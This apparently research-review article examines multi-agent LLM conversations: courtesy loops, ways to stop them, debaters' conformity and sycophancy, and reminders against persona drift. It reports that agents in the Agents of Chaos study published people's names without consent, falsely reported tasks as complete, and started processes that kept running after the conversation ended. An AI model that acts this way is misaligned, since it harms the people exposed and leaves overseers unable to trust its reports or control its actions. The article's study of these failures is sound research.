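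The second control needs care in a conversation, because an agent working alone receives less text. A scripted partner with a neutral style can supply the missing messages without adapting to the agent. Suppose a classifier identifies two personas 98% of the time at the start and 70% of the time after they have talked to each other. If the rate is 75% after each has talked to the scripted partner for equally long, 23 of the 28 lost percentage points can be explained without mutual influence.

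## Courtesy loops and conversations that do not end

Mutual feedback also makes conversations hard to end. Two agents that have finished their task may keep thanking each other because every thank-you gives the partner something to answer. CAMEL's developers reported such endless thanks and goodbyes in 2023. A partner that tends to flatter may prolong these exchanges, since flattery spreads between models.

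Suppose that the hotel agent has just confirmed the booking. A courtesy loop can then develop in these steps:

1. The customer agent thanks the hotel agent and says goodbye.
2. The program alternates between the agents regardless of what they write, so it calls the hotel agent.
3. The hotel agent's input ends with thanks. The most fitting reply is another courtesy, such as a wish for a pleasant stay.
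4. The program calls the customer agent, whose input now ends with a kind wish. The most fitting reply is more thanks.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat. Each round adds two courtesies to both agents' histories, which makes the next one more likely.

Every message in the loop is a reasonable reply to the one before it, and both agents can stay in role throughout. Assistant training probably makes the loop worse by encouraging offers of further help, which call for a reply even more strongly than thanks do.

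### How people fall silent

People face a similar problem when they end a conversation. Each turn normally calls for a reply, so they need to reach a point where silence no longer counts as a failure to answer. The sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks described in 1973 how they do this. One speaker says something like "Well, okay" without adding anything new, which gives the other a chance to raise unfinished business. If the other also has nothing to add, they exchange goodbyes and stop talking.

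Language models can learn from human text how people say goodbye, but the last step in ending a conversation is to stay silent. An agent normally writes something whenever it is given a turn, so the program has to give it a way to say nothing.

In a two-week experiment reported in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service, while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. An agent named Ash published researchers' names without their consent, then agreed to leave the server when one of those researchers pressed it. It announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but still replied whenever somebody new addressed it. Ash had no function for muting incoming messages or stopping its own processing.

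OpenClaw, the software that ran these agents, does let them stay silent in another situation. By default, it prompts an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the agent replies with a fixed code, which OpenClaw discards. The same method could end a courtesy loop. An agent with nothing to add would reply with the code, and the other agent would receive nothing to answer.

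### Repetition without politeness

Conversations can also get stuck without any courtesies. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, Mistral Nemo Base 2407 and Llama 2 13B. Neither model had assistant training, and the researchers gave them no roles or instructions. Each model read only the other's latest message and continued it with at most 50 tokens.

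The researchers started 50 conversations from different sentences, taking ten each from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and a set written by GPT-4o. Each conversation ran for 25 messages per model. The researchers inspected the conversations and judged that 35 of the 50 fell into repetition. One moved from train stations at night to coffee shops and ended with a list of local places, in which nearly every sentence began "I like to go to the local".

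With only 50 conversations, the true rate for this setup could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. Maiti and colleagues don't give an average for when the repetition began, but they report that it varied widely, from early in the conversation to the last few turns. A constant risk would produce a similar spread. If each message had a 2.4% chance of starting a loop that never ended, about 70% of conversations would be stuck by message 50.

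The researchers used four measures to compare each message with the one before it: similarity of meaning, shared words, shared phrases, and a coherence score based on which words tend to occur together. Similarity of meaning gave the clearest signal. In most of the stuck conversations, the distance in meaning between successive messages dropped sharply and stayed low.

Loops therefore require neither courtesy nor assistant training. But the study provides little evidence about how often today's agents would get stuck, because its models had no access to the earlier conversation. Once a message consisted of a repetitive list, the next model had nothing else to continue. With a full history, the models might return to the original topic, or they might have more repetition to copy. Some conversations between Kandra and colleagues' GPT-4o agents also ended in repeating patterns.

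### How often working systems fail to stop

Cemri and colleagues (2025) provided the usual classification of such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they identified 14 kinds of failure in logs from seven software frameworks. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) reproduces a caption that gives the number of logs as 1,642.

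Two of the 14 kinds are relevant here. One is step repetition, in which an agent needlessly redoes completed work. The other is unawareness of termination conditions, in which an agent doesn't recognise that it should stop. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes this as "causing unnecessary loops".

The percentages for individual failures have changed between versions of the classification, so *Maat* (2026) leaves them out. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the classification to its own investigation agents and gives rates of 15.7% for step repetition, 12.4% for unawareness of termination conditions and 6.2% for stopping too early. It also reports that, with Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so the 15.7% is probably a share of all recorded failures, not of runs.

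Repetition was at least as common in the successful runs, so it isn't always a fault. An investigator may have a good reason to repeat a search. These rates also don't show how common courtesy loops are. The classification has no category for them, and *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* describes it as based on runs that failed their tasks. That would exclude two agents that book a room as asked and then keep saying goodbye.

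Keeping separate histories may prevent some repetition, but not all of it. Maiti and colleagues' models shared no memory and still repeated each other's text. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition requires a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent has its own context, which may be true of steps in a common workflow.

### A conversation that lasted nine days

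Shapira and colleagues initially thought that two of their agents had entered an endless loop by accident, and the agents' owner shut one down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt the agents to write more. The researchers then tried to produce a loop on purpose.

In one attempt, a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux saw its own messages in the chat under its user ID and thought a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation. Losing track of who said what can prolong a conversation without making it endless.

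In another, much longer attempt, the researcher told both agents to answer each message with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In it, they designed a protocol for coordinating agents. They were following an instruction that guaranteed another question to answer, so this was not a courtesy loop. It does show that an exchange can look productive even when nobody has decided when it should end.

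Flux also set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. In a separate test, Ash was asked to monitor a file and started two background scripts with no stopping condition. Processes that agents start during a conversation can keep running after it ends.

### What a loop costs

A farewell is short, but an agent has to process the whole conversation before writing it. Suppose that a conversation has reached *H* tokens and the agents exchange *n* further messages of *L* tokens each. If nothing is cached, they read

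$$\text{input tokens}=nH+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}L$$

If agents exchange 100 messages of 30 tokens each after an 8,000-token history, they read 948,500 input tokens in total, 800,000 from rereading the history and 148,500 from rereading the new messages. They write only 3,000 tokens, so they read about 316 tokens for every one they write.

Most of the input tokens come from rereading the old history, so the total grows almost in proportion to the number of extra messages. Stopping the loop after ten messages would reduce the input to 81,350 tokens.

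Caching reduces the bill because the provider stores input it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. In this example, only about 6,000 of the input tokens would be new. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the loop would cost about as much as 100,000 ordinary input tokens.

At this history length, the 60,000 tokens that Shapira and colleagues report would cover only seven messages. Their figure probably counts just the text the agents wrote, or else the agents read much shorter histories.

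### Ways to stop a conversation

Developers can let the agents decide when to stop, have the program apply a rule, or ask another model. Each method can let a loop continue or cut off useful work:

| Method | Why a loop may continue | Why the conversation may end too early |
|---|---|---|
| Stop phrase written by an agent | The agent omits it or adds other words | The agent mentions the phrase without meaning to stop |
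| End-conversation tool called by an agent | The agent says goodbye without calling it | One agent calls it while the other still has business |
| Turn limit | The agents use up all the remaining turns | The task needs more turns |
| Repetition check | The agents keep varying their courtesies | The task requires similar messages |
| Separate detector | A polite question looks like unfinished business | Thanks for one answer look like a farewell |
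| External task check | The task fails or leaves no record | The record appears before the agents settle the details |

Whether a stop phrase ends a conversation depends on exactly what the program looks for. LangChain's program missed FINISHED because other words came before it. A program that accepted the word anywhere in a message would have ended that conversation, but it would also have ended it if the customer had written, "I'll say FINISHED once you confirm the refund."

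An end-conversation tool avoids this problem because calling a function is separate from writing a message, but the agent still has to call the tool instead of writing another polite reply. Ash's repeated announcements suggest that an agent can say it is done, so a tool might have worked there. However, a model could say goodbye without calling the tool.

A turn limit is the only method in the table that always stops the conversation, but it cannot distinguish a loop from slow progress. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) examined failed runs of three agent systems and attributed 17.24% of failures in AutoGen-Code, 5.26% in RCLAgent and none in SWE-Agent to "Round Limitation", presumably meaning that the agents ran out of rounds. The two percentages are consistent with 5 of 29 cases and 1 of 19, so they are only a rough guide to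 how often limits interrupt work.

Repetition checks look for the pattern itself. Maiti and colleagues' version has three steps:

1. Measure the distance between each message and the previous one.
2. Check whether the distance is below a cutoff, chosen by comparison with conversations that people have labelled.
3. Report a loop when this happens three times in a row.

The choice of distance matters for courtesy loops. The Jaccard distance between two messages with word sets *A* and *B* is

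$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

"Thank you, have a great stay" and "Thank you, have a great day" share five of seven distinct words, so the distance between them is 0.29. "My pleasure, enjoy your visit" continues the same loop but shares no words with either, so its distance from both is 1, the maximum. A measure based on meaning would probably detect the repetition. Neither measure would flag Ash and Flux's conversation while they were still inventing new parts of their protocol.

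### SPASM's detector

The model that ends conversations in Luo and Laban's SPASM reads only the most recent messages. It applies three rules, all of which the conversation must meet:

- The client's last message shows clear closure, as in "thanks", "that helps" or "that's all".
- That message contains no question.
- The recent messages introduce no new concern or problem.

The program checks after the responder replies, so the responder can answer the client's thanks before the conversation ends. As a fallback, Luo and Laban limit each agent to 25 messages.

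These rules should stop most ordinary courtesy loops, but they could fail when an agent has lost its role. If the client starts speaking as the helper and ends every message with "Is there anything else I can help you with?", the detector would probably let the conversation continue until the limit because each message contains a question. Shekkizhar and colleagues' confused customer agent asked its hotel partner a question of this kind.

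The same rules could also stop a negotiation too soon. A customer might reply to a quoted room price with "Thanks, that helps", intending to accept it in the next message. The reply signals closure and contains no question or concern, but the room hasn't been booked. A detector given only recent messages could easily miss that, especially if its instructions don't mention the booking.

An external task check would not make this mistake, because it would look in the hotel's booking records. It is also safer than accepting an agent's word that it has finished. In several cases, Shapira and colleagues' agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. Once the booking appears, the program could allow each agent one more message to say goodbye and then end the conversation.

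### Why requiring agreement can prolong a loop

Requiring both agents to agree before a conversation ends stops one from leaving while the other has business to finish. But if the agents don't reliably signal that they are done, this rule makes a loop last longer.

Suppose that both have finished and that each new message contains a stop signal with probability *q*, whatever the partner wrote. If either agent can end the conversation, it takes an average of 1/*q* messages. If both have to signal at some point, the first signal takes 1/*q* messages. The partner then writes every second message, starting with the next one, so its signal takes another 2/*q* − 1. The total is

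$$\frac{3}{q}-1$$

If the program requires signals in two consecutive messages, the average rises to

$$\frac{1+q}{q^2}$$

| Chance of a signal per message | Either agent can stop | Both must signal once | Both must signal in consecutive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 messages | 2.3 messages | 2.3 messages |
| 50% | 2 messages | 5 messages | 6 messages |
| 20% | 5 messages | 14 messages | 30 messages |

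Requiring two consecutive signals to end a conversation adds few turns if agents nearly always signal when they have finished. If they signal on only 20% of turns, the average loop is six times as long as it would be if one signal were enough. Real loops may be shorter than this, because one agent's signal could prompt the other's. They may also be longer, if the partner responds to a proposal to stop with another thank-you.

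A program could instead end the conversation after one agent signals that it is finished, unless the partner's next message raises unfinished business. This is closer to what Schegloff and Sacks observed, since the partner can continue but doesn't have to agree explicitly to stop. The program would still have to tell unfinished business from another courtesy, which brings back the problems of a separate detector.

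### Ending too early

Agents that can stop more easily are at greater risk of stopping before the work is done. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes a failure in which an agent files its result while a request is still outstanding. In the hotel example, the customer agent might report to its owner before the hotel has answered a question about late checkout.

A software test can miss the failure it was designed to find if a simulated user says goodbye too early. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models followed instructions such as a tutor's duty never to give students the final answer, with GPT-5-mini playing the users. If a simulated student thanked the tutor for its first hint and left, the test would end before the student had pressed for the answer. The average turn at which a model first broke its instructions ranged from 1.8 to 4.7, so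 conversations that ended after one reply would have missed many violations.

Ghate and colleagues therefore tell the simulated user not to wrap up after a partial answer. A monitor, another model call, checks each user message before the tested model receives it. If the user seems to be ending the conversation too soon, the monitor marks the message as a "premature resolution" and the simulated user has to generate a new one. After three failed attempts, the program abandons the conversation.

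The monitor can also end a conversation once it has passed a minimum length, but only if the user has explored several aspects of the problem, received specific help with each and run out of questions, or has truly given up. The program limits every conversation to eight turns regardless.

In SPASM, which is designed to generate natural conversations, a message such as "Thank you, that's all I needed" is a reason to stop. RoleFUZZER may rewrite the same message, because its test needs the user to keep pressing. A detector therefore has to account for the purpose of the conversation as well as the wording. RoleFUZZER's monitor also rejects nearly word-for-word repeats of earlier messages but allows a user to make the same demand in new words.

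The monitor caused the simulator to revise 16% of user messages, but that figure covers every kind of problem, including unnatural wording, so it doesn't show how often simulated users tried to leave early. The safeguards may also make simulated users harder to satisfy than real ones, since the prompt encourages them to reveal further complications after a useful answer. Human raters found 87.1% of the user messages acceptably natural for the character, but a simulated user can write natural messages and still continue longer than a real person would. Comparing when simulated and real users leave similar conversations would show whether the safeguards overcorrect.

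## Whether debaters and critics keep their assigned positions

A debater that agrees too early can't test an argument, just as a simulated customer that gives up too early can't test a support bot. Developers have agents oppose each other mainly because a critic may catch errors the first agent missed. Two agents with different answers may also consider more possibilities than one would. If a person or another model has to choose between the answers, the debate provides a case for each.

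In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) argued that once a model is confident in an answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They called this "degeneration of thought" and proposed a debate between two agents as the remedy.

### Defending a side and looking for the answer

Some debaters are told to defend a side throughout, like a lawyer, and they fail at their role if they concede, even when their opponent is right. Others are told to find the right answer and may change their minds, so the debate has worked if a good argument leads one of them to give up a wrong answer.

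Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, used truth-seeking debaters. They prompted each agent to treat the other agents' solutions "as additional advice" and answer the question again. Liang and colleagues combined truth-seeking with assigned disagreement. They told all debaters that the objective was to find the correct answer, but they also told the negative debater, "You disagree with the affirmative side's points." If the affirmative side is right, the negative debater can't follow both instructions.

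### How much disagreement to ask for

In Liang and colleagues' debates, the affirmative debater answers first and the negative debater responds. A judge model ends the debate if its verdict is that they have reached the correct solution. Otherwise they continue for up to three rounds.

The researchers tried this on 200 arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, the solver must work out how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The tempting answer is three, but the correct answer is four. GPT-3.5 solved 26.0% of the puzzles alone, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate. Taking the most common of several independent answers, a simpler method, solved 29.5%, or 15 fewer puzzles than debate.

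Liang and colleagues also had debaters translate Chinese sentences with ambiguous words into English, and varied how strongly the prompt demanded disagreement. Some pressure to disagree improved the translations. When the prompt required disagreement on every point, the debaters disagreed 98.8% of the time, but a weaker demand produced better translations. The researchers suspect that such debates become more about winning than finding the answer. Forcing a debate to continue after the judge would have stopped it also made translations worse.

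When GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge, it chose the negative side in 124 of 200 debates and the affirmative side in 67. As a judge, it also favoured GPT-4 debaters over GPT-3.5 debaters, whichever side they took. Liang and colleagues call this partiality, but the GPT-4 debaters may have given better answers. Having GPT-3.5 judge the same debates would help to separate the two explanations.

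### Partisans that move toward the model's own view

Political debates have no correct answers to check against, so researchers have to ask the agents where they stand. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), simulated Republicans and Democrats discussed gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Some debates included a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American", which let the researchers observe the model's default view. After each round, every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The program kept these ratings out of the conversation.

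The third agent's ratings stayed roughly constant, while the partisans' ratings moved toward them. On the three topics where the default view was close to the Democrats', the Republicans gave up much of their position. Most of the movement came in the first round.

Agents playing Republicans also became more moderate when they talked only to each other, so persuasion by an opponent can't fully explain the shift. People usually become more extreme among those who agree with them. The result looks more like the return to a default character that Luz de Araujo and colleagues observed in fictional personas.

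Taubenfeld and colleagues tested the influence of the default view by training the open model Mistral 7B on answers it had written as a Republican. Agents, including those playing Democrats, then expressed more Republican views even though their personas were unchanged. This shows that the model's leaning affects the characters it plays. It is weaker evidence about how agents' positions change during a debate, because the training also changed their starting positions.

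Baltaji and colleagues reported in their abstract that agents were less consistent when told to debate than when told to collaborate, but their detailed results are mixed. Debaters claimed the wrong nationality less often than collaborators, and debaters that opened the discussion changed their opinion less often. After the discussion, 1.1% of debaters' private opinions were ones nobody had expressed before, compared with 1.64% of collaborators'.

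The study also doesn't establish that an instruction to debate generally makes agents' private opinions less stable. Among agents that began as the only dissenter in a group of five, 46% changed their answer after a debate and 51% after a collaboration. With roughly 225 groups in each condition, chance could easily produce this difference. Among agents in a majority of four, 31% changed their answer after a debate and 28% after a collaboration.

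Even when all five agents began with the same opinion, about one in seven gave a different private answer after the debate. No majority had opposed these agents at the start, so a change of answer alone does not show conformity.

### Softening, reversal and persistence

Ko and Geiping tracked the agents' stances in the 20-turn debates they used to study convergence. After each turn, the agent filled in a questionnaire about its position, with the whole conversation in its input.

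When different models debated each other, Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to move toward neutral positions, whether they were assigned to support or oppose the statement. Some GPT agents assigned to oppose it became supportive. Grok stayed strongly supportive.

Grok also leaned toward support in conversations where neither agent had a side to defend. The supporter's role therefore matched its default view, so keeping that role is weak evidence that Grok would hold any position it was assigned. A fair comparison of models would measure how far each moves from its assigned side, both when that side matches its default view and when it doesn't.

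Grok's messages became more similar to its partner's even though their stances stayed apart. An agent might report doubts on a questionnaire while continuing to argue its side, so judging whether a debater kept its position requires checking its arguments as well as its answers.

### Separating conformity from second thoughts

An agent may change its answer simply because someone has asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. Their procedure was:

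1. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answer a multiple-choice question from MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge.
2. If the copies disagree, each answers again in three separate calls, all starting from its first answer.
3. In one call, it reconsiders alone. In another, it sees the other agents' answers, and in the third, their answers and reasoning.

This gave 5,200 combinations of an agent and a question. Hao and colleagues put each change into the first category that fitted:

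- *Reconsideration instability* means that the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone.
- *Strict conformity* means that it kept its answer alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing the answers.
- *Reasoning-only adoption* means that it kept its answer in both of those calls but switched to another agent's answer after also seeing the reasoning.

| Pattern | Cases | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to another wrong answer |
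|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reasoning-only adoption | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents thus changed their answers in 37% of cases without seeing anyone else's. Of the 3,277 cases in which they didn't, strict conformity occurred in

$$\frac{960}{3277}=29.3\%$$

When agents conformed, they changed slightly more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Agents that changed their answers only when they saw the reasoning made slightly more answers wrong than right.

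Reconsideration instability combines the effect of reconsidering with random variation. On a separate set of 198 difficult science questions, Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question three times in identical calls. Two answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time, even with the randomness setting at zero. When the model was shown its earlier answer and told to answer again, it changed 8.8% of answers. Telling it to "reconsider" raised this to 16.7%, so the wording alone accounted for about 8 percentage points.

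The conformity rate probably still includes some random changes, because an agent that keeps its answer in one call might change it in the next. A second call without peers would show how many of the 3,277 apparently stable answers change anyway, and subtracting those changes would give a better estimate of the peers' influence.

Another experiment provides stronger evidence that peers' answers influence agents. Hao and colleagues took 250 initially wrong answers and showed the agents made-up answers from four peers, changing only how many were correct. Agents reached the right answer 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Random variation can't explain a difference this large, since each agent started from the same answer in all four conditions.

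Models also differ in how stable their answers are. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% after seeing other agents' answers, so seeing them may have made its own answers more stable. Without the solo condition, researchers could have mistaken all of those changes for conformity.

### Sycophancy between debaters

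Yao and colleagues define sycophancy in debate as excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its task. They ran five-round debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with and without a judge. The table gives their results on MMLU-Pro. For mixed groups, "alone" refers to the better model.

| Debaters | Accuracy alone | Debate without judge | Debate with judge | Collapse without judge | Collapse with judge |
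|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% | 71.1% | 62.7% | 45.8% |
| Two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 36.8% |
| Qwen and Llama | 66.5% | 65.8% | 72.3% | 55.3% | 41.6% |
| Three Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% | 72.8% | 31.7% | 36.4% |
| Three Llama | 62.9% | 65.2% | 66.3% | 36.6% | 31.3% |
| Two Qwen and one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% | 74.2% | 27.5% | 36.8% |

Disagreement collapse can occur when agents initially disagree and at least one of them is right. Without a judge, a debate counts as a collapse if the agents don't all end up with the correct answer. The name is somewhat misleading, because a debate in which a correct agent holds out for five rounds against a stubborn partner counts as a collapse even though the disagreement never ended. With a judge, the collapse rate is how often the judge chooses a wrong answer in these cases.

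In two-agent debates, the judge may help partly by breaking ties, which a majority vote of two can't do. The three-agent debates were more accurate than one model alone, but a vote among three independent answers might provide some of that gain. In Hao and colleagues' study, voting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.2% before any discussion, and having each agent reconsider alone raised it to 77.35%. Debate with full reasoning also reached 77.35% but used 57% more tokens.

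To find out why debaters gave up correct answers, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how much each agent echoed the others without reasoning independently. Agents with higher ratings abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.902. This is consistent with capitulation, but the two measures aren't independent, because Yao and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to look for changes that match other agents' answers. An agent that abandons its answer is therefore more likely to get a high rating.

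Yao and colleagues then gave debaters one of eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker", who is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who seeks harmony. Pairs of peacemakers usually did badly. The researchers recommend mixing the two types, but the benefit was small. In debates between two Qwen agents about common-sense questions, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% across persona pairings, compared with 83.6% without personas. When Qwen debated Llama on the same questions, two troublemakers did best.

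Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) found in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* that agents' conformity also depended on the model, how long the agents had interacted and the size of the majority.

Unlike these debaters, who all had answers of their own, a reviewer only comments on another agent's drafts, and its failures may be harder to detect. If its objections become milder from one draft to the next, the drafts may have improved or the reviewer may have given in. Putting a known error into every draft would help tell the two apart, because a reliable reviewer should keep reporting it.

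### Persuasion, capitulation or shared bias

Agreement can arise in at least three ways, and a transcript may look much the same in each:

| Explanation | Why the agent changes its position | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The argument changes its assessment | Replace the argument with irrelevant text of the same length |
| Capitulation | It gives in because others disagree | Vary the number of opponents but keep the argument the same |
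| Shared bias | The model already tends toward that position | Have the agent reconsider alone or with an agent on its own side |

Following a majority isn't always capitulation, because other agents' answers can be evidence. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, each equally likely to be correct, and that every agent independently has a probability *p* of being right. If *m* others all disagree with an agent, the odds that the agent is right are

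$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1-m}$$

With *p* = 0.6 and four opponents, the agent has only a 23% chance of being right, so it should change its answer. But if the four are copies of one model that make the same mistakes, they provide no more evidence than one opponent, and the agent's chance of being right is 50%. A debater can therefore give a majority too much weight, even if deferring to that many independent experts would be sensible.

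Hao and colleagues tested how much the argument itself matters. They gave an agent a question and presented the correct answer as the agent's own earlier answer, without telling it that the answer was correct. They also showed it a peer's wrong answer in four versions. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent adopted the wrong answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
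|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Wrong answer with a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Wrong answer with generic text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Wrong answer with a plausible but false explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o was likely to give way, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary debates. The differences between the rows are more useful. All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with a plausible explanation, which suggests that they respond to content. GPT-4o also gave way more often to text that merely looked like reasoning, while DeepSeek gave way less often. The effect on GPT-4o was much smaller in a second version of the test, and the messages differed in length, so it may not be a general weakness.

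A false explanation can persuade an agent as well as a true one, so even if researchers showed that every change of position came from an argument, they would still need to check whether the new answers were better. For political questions and other matters of opinion, there may be no agreed way to check this.

### When a correct critic gives in

A majority vote can hide whether a critic kept its position. Suppose five agents check a hotel offer for a customer with a $150 limit. The room costs $140 and late checkout adds $20. Four agents overlook the extra charge and accept the offer. The fifth, the critic, correctly objects that the total is $160.

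The group accepts a wrong answer by four votes to one. After a discussion, the critic gives in and the vote becomes five to none. A developer who records only the majority's answer sees no change, even though the group now appears unanimous and the dissenting vote that could have warned of the error is gone.

In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, a correct agent with no supporters adopted a peer's wrong answer 68.4% of the time when it saw only the others' answers, and 95.9% of the time when it also saw their reasoning. These figures come from 98 cases in which the agent had kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. If the hotel critic behaved similarly, it would keep its objection in about 32 of 100 discussions where it saw only answers, and in about 4 of 100 where it also saw reasoning.

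The comparison is only approximate because Hao and colleagues' agents weren't told to act as critics, and their opponents didn't always agree with one another. An agent told to act as a critic might hold its position longer. Still, if a developer relies on a person to review split votes, letting the agents discuss the question first and keeping only their final vote would remove most of the warnings.

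A majority vote can also hide harm when the majority is right. If four of five agents start with the correct answer and one abandons it, the group still decides correctly by three votes to two. Across the study's 4,900 questions, discussion with full reasoning corrected 107 majority answers that had been wrong after solo reconsideration and replaced 107 correct ones with wrong ones, so overall accuracy did not change.

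### Assigned and authentic dissent

Organisations have long appointed devil's advocates, who argue against the group's preferred decision whatever their own opinion. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as sincere disagreement. In an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant preferred a low award and learned that two others did too. In some groups, another person argued for a high award.

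The dissenter's arguments were the same in every case because the researchers had written them in advance. In one condition, participants believed the arguments reflected the dissenter's real opinion. In another, they knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers separated original thoughts from paraphrases of what others had said.

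Devil's advocates seemed mainly to make people think of more support for the view they already held. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then measured the quantity and quality of groups' solutions, and varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and whether that opinion matched the assigned one. According to Ozan Varol's (2018) summary, genuine dissent helped, but having a devil's advocate made little difference compared with having no dissenter.

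In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that someone who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking. She adds that even a mistaken dissenter can help by breaking a majority's unanimity.

The comparison with language models is limited because Nemeth measured how dissent affected the listeners, not whether the dissenter kept the position. An assigned critic could stay in role for twenty turns without making its partner consider anything new. The experiments on models could miss this failure because they mostly measure accuracy and changes of answer. Measuring whether the number of distinct solutions increases would be closer to what Nemeth's team did.

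It is also unclear what authentic dissent would mean for a model. The nearest equivalent may be an agent that reached a different answer before the discussion, as some of Hao and colleagues' agents did, rather than one whose prompt assigned it a side. But its partner normally sees only the messages and doesn't know which kind of dissenter wrote them. If the effect in humans depends on knowing that the opposition is an act, it might disappear when the partner doesn't know. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same objection and telling some that its author had reached the conclusion independently and others that its author had been instructed to disagree.

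## Ways to keep roles and voices distinct

An agent that has to disagree, bargain or play a customer is useful only while it stays in that role. Developers can try to keep it there through its prompts, the message format, the model itself or the design of the whole system. Inception prompts, correct labels and split-softmax each help with part of the problem, but agents using them still flipped roles or drifted.

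### Repeating the instructions

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026) is the most thorough comparison of reminders. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played students with strong or moderate ADHD, and DeepSeek also played the friend they talked to. Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 from each side.

After every four messages, the same four models acted as judges. They read only those four messages, without the student's instructions, and rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3. The researchers averaged the judges' ratings and added them up to get a score between 0 and 54. A falling score meant the student was showing fewer symptoms.

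They tested three kinds of reminder:

- *Full prompt.* The program repeats the whole description of the student.
- *Short reminder.* Two fixed sentences tell the student to remember its persona and to continue in a way that reflects it.
- *Specific correction.* Another model compares the current rating of each symptom with its rating after the first four messages. It then writes two to four sentences about what the student is showing too little or too much of.

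The full prompt and the short reminder came either on a fixed schedule (after messages 8, 16 and 24) or whenever the total had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The specific correction always depended on the score. The program removed each reminder after the student's next reply, and the friend never saw it. Each row of the table covers 200 conversations.

| Reminder | Median number of reminders | Average score at the start | Average score at the end | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
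|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | none |
| Short, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, triggered by score | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full prompt, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full prompt, triggered by score | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The 87% figure covers only the period after message 8, when reminders could first take effect. Over the whole conversation, students with specific corrections lost 7.7 points, 61% less than the 19.9 points lost by students without reminders. Without reminders, the score fell by 2.39 points per four messages after message 8, so about 8 of the 19.9 points were lost by message 8. Starting the reminders earlier might prevent some of this early loss, but the researchers didn't test that.

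Some of the early fall may also be harmless. A student may mention many difficulties at first and then focus on one, which gives the judges fewer chances to see the others.

Triggering reminders based on the score had no clear benefit over scheduling them. With triggered reminders, the score fell more slowly, by 0.11 points per four messages, but the 95% interval ran from 0.08 points faster to 0.29 points slower. The full prompt outperformed the short reminder by 0.28 points (0.10 to 0.46). For students with moderate symptoms, the short reminder had no significant effect.

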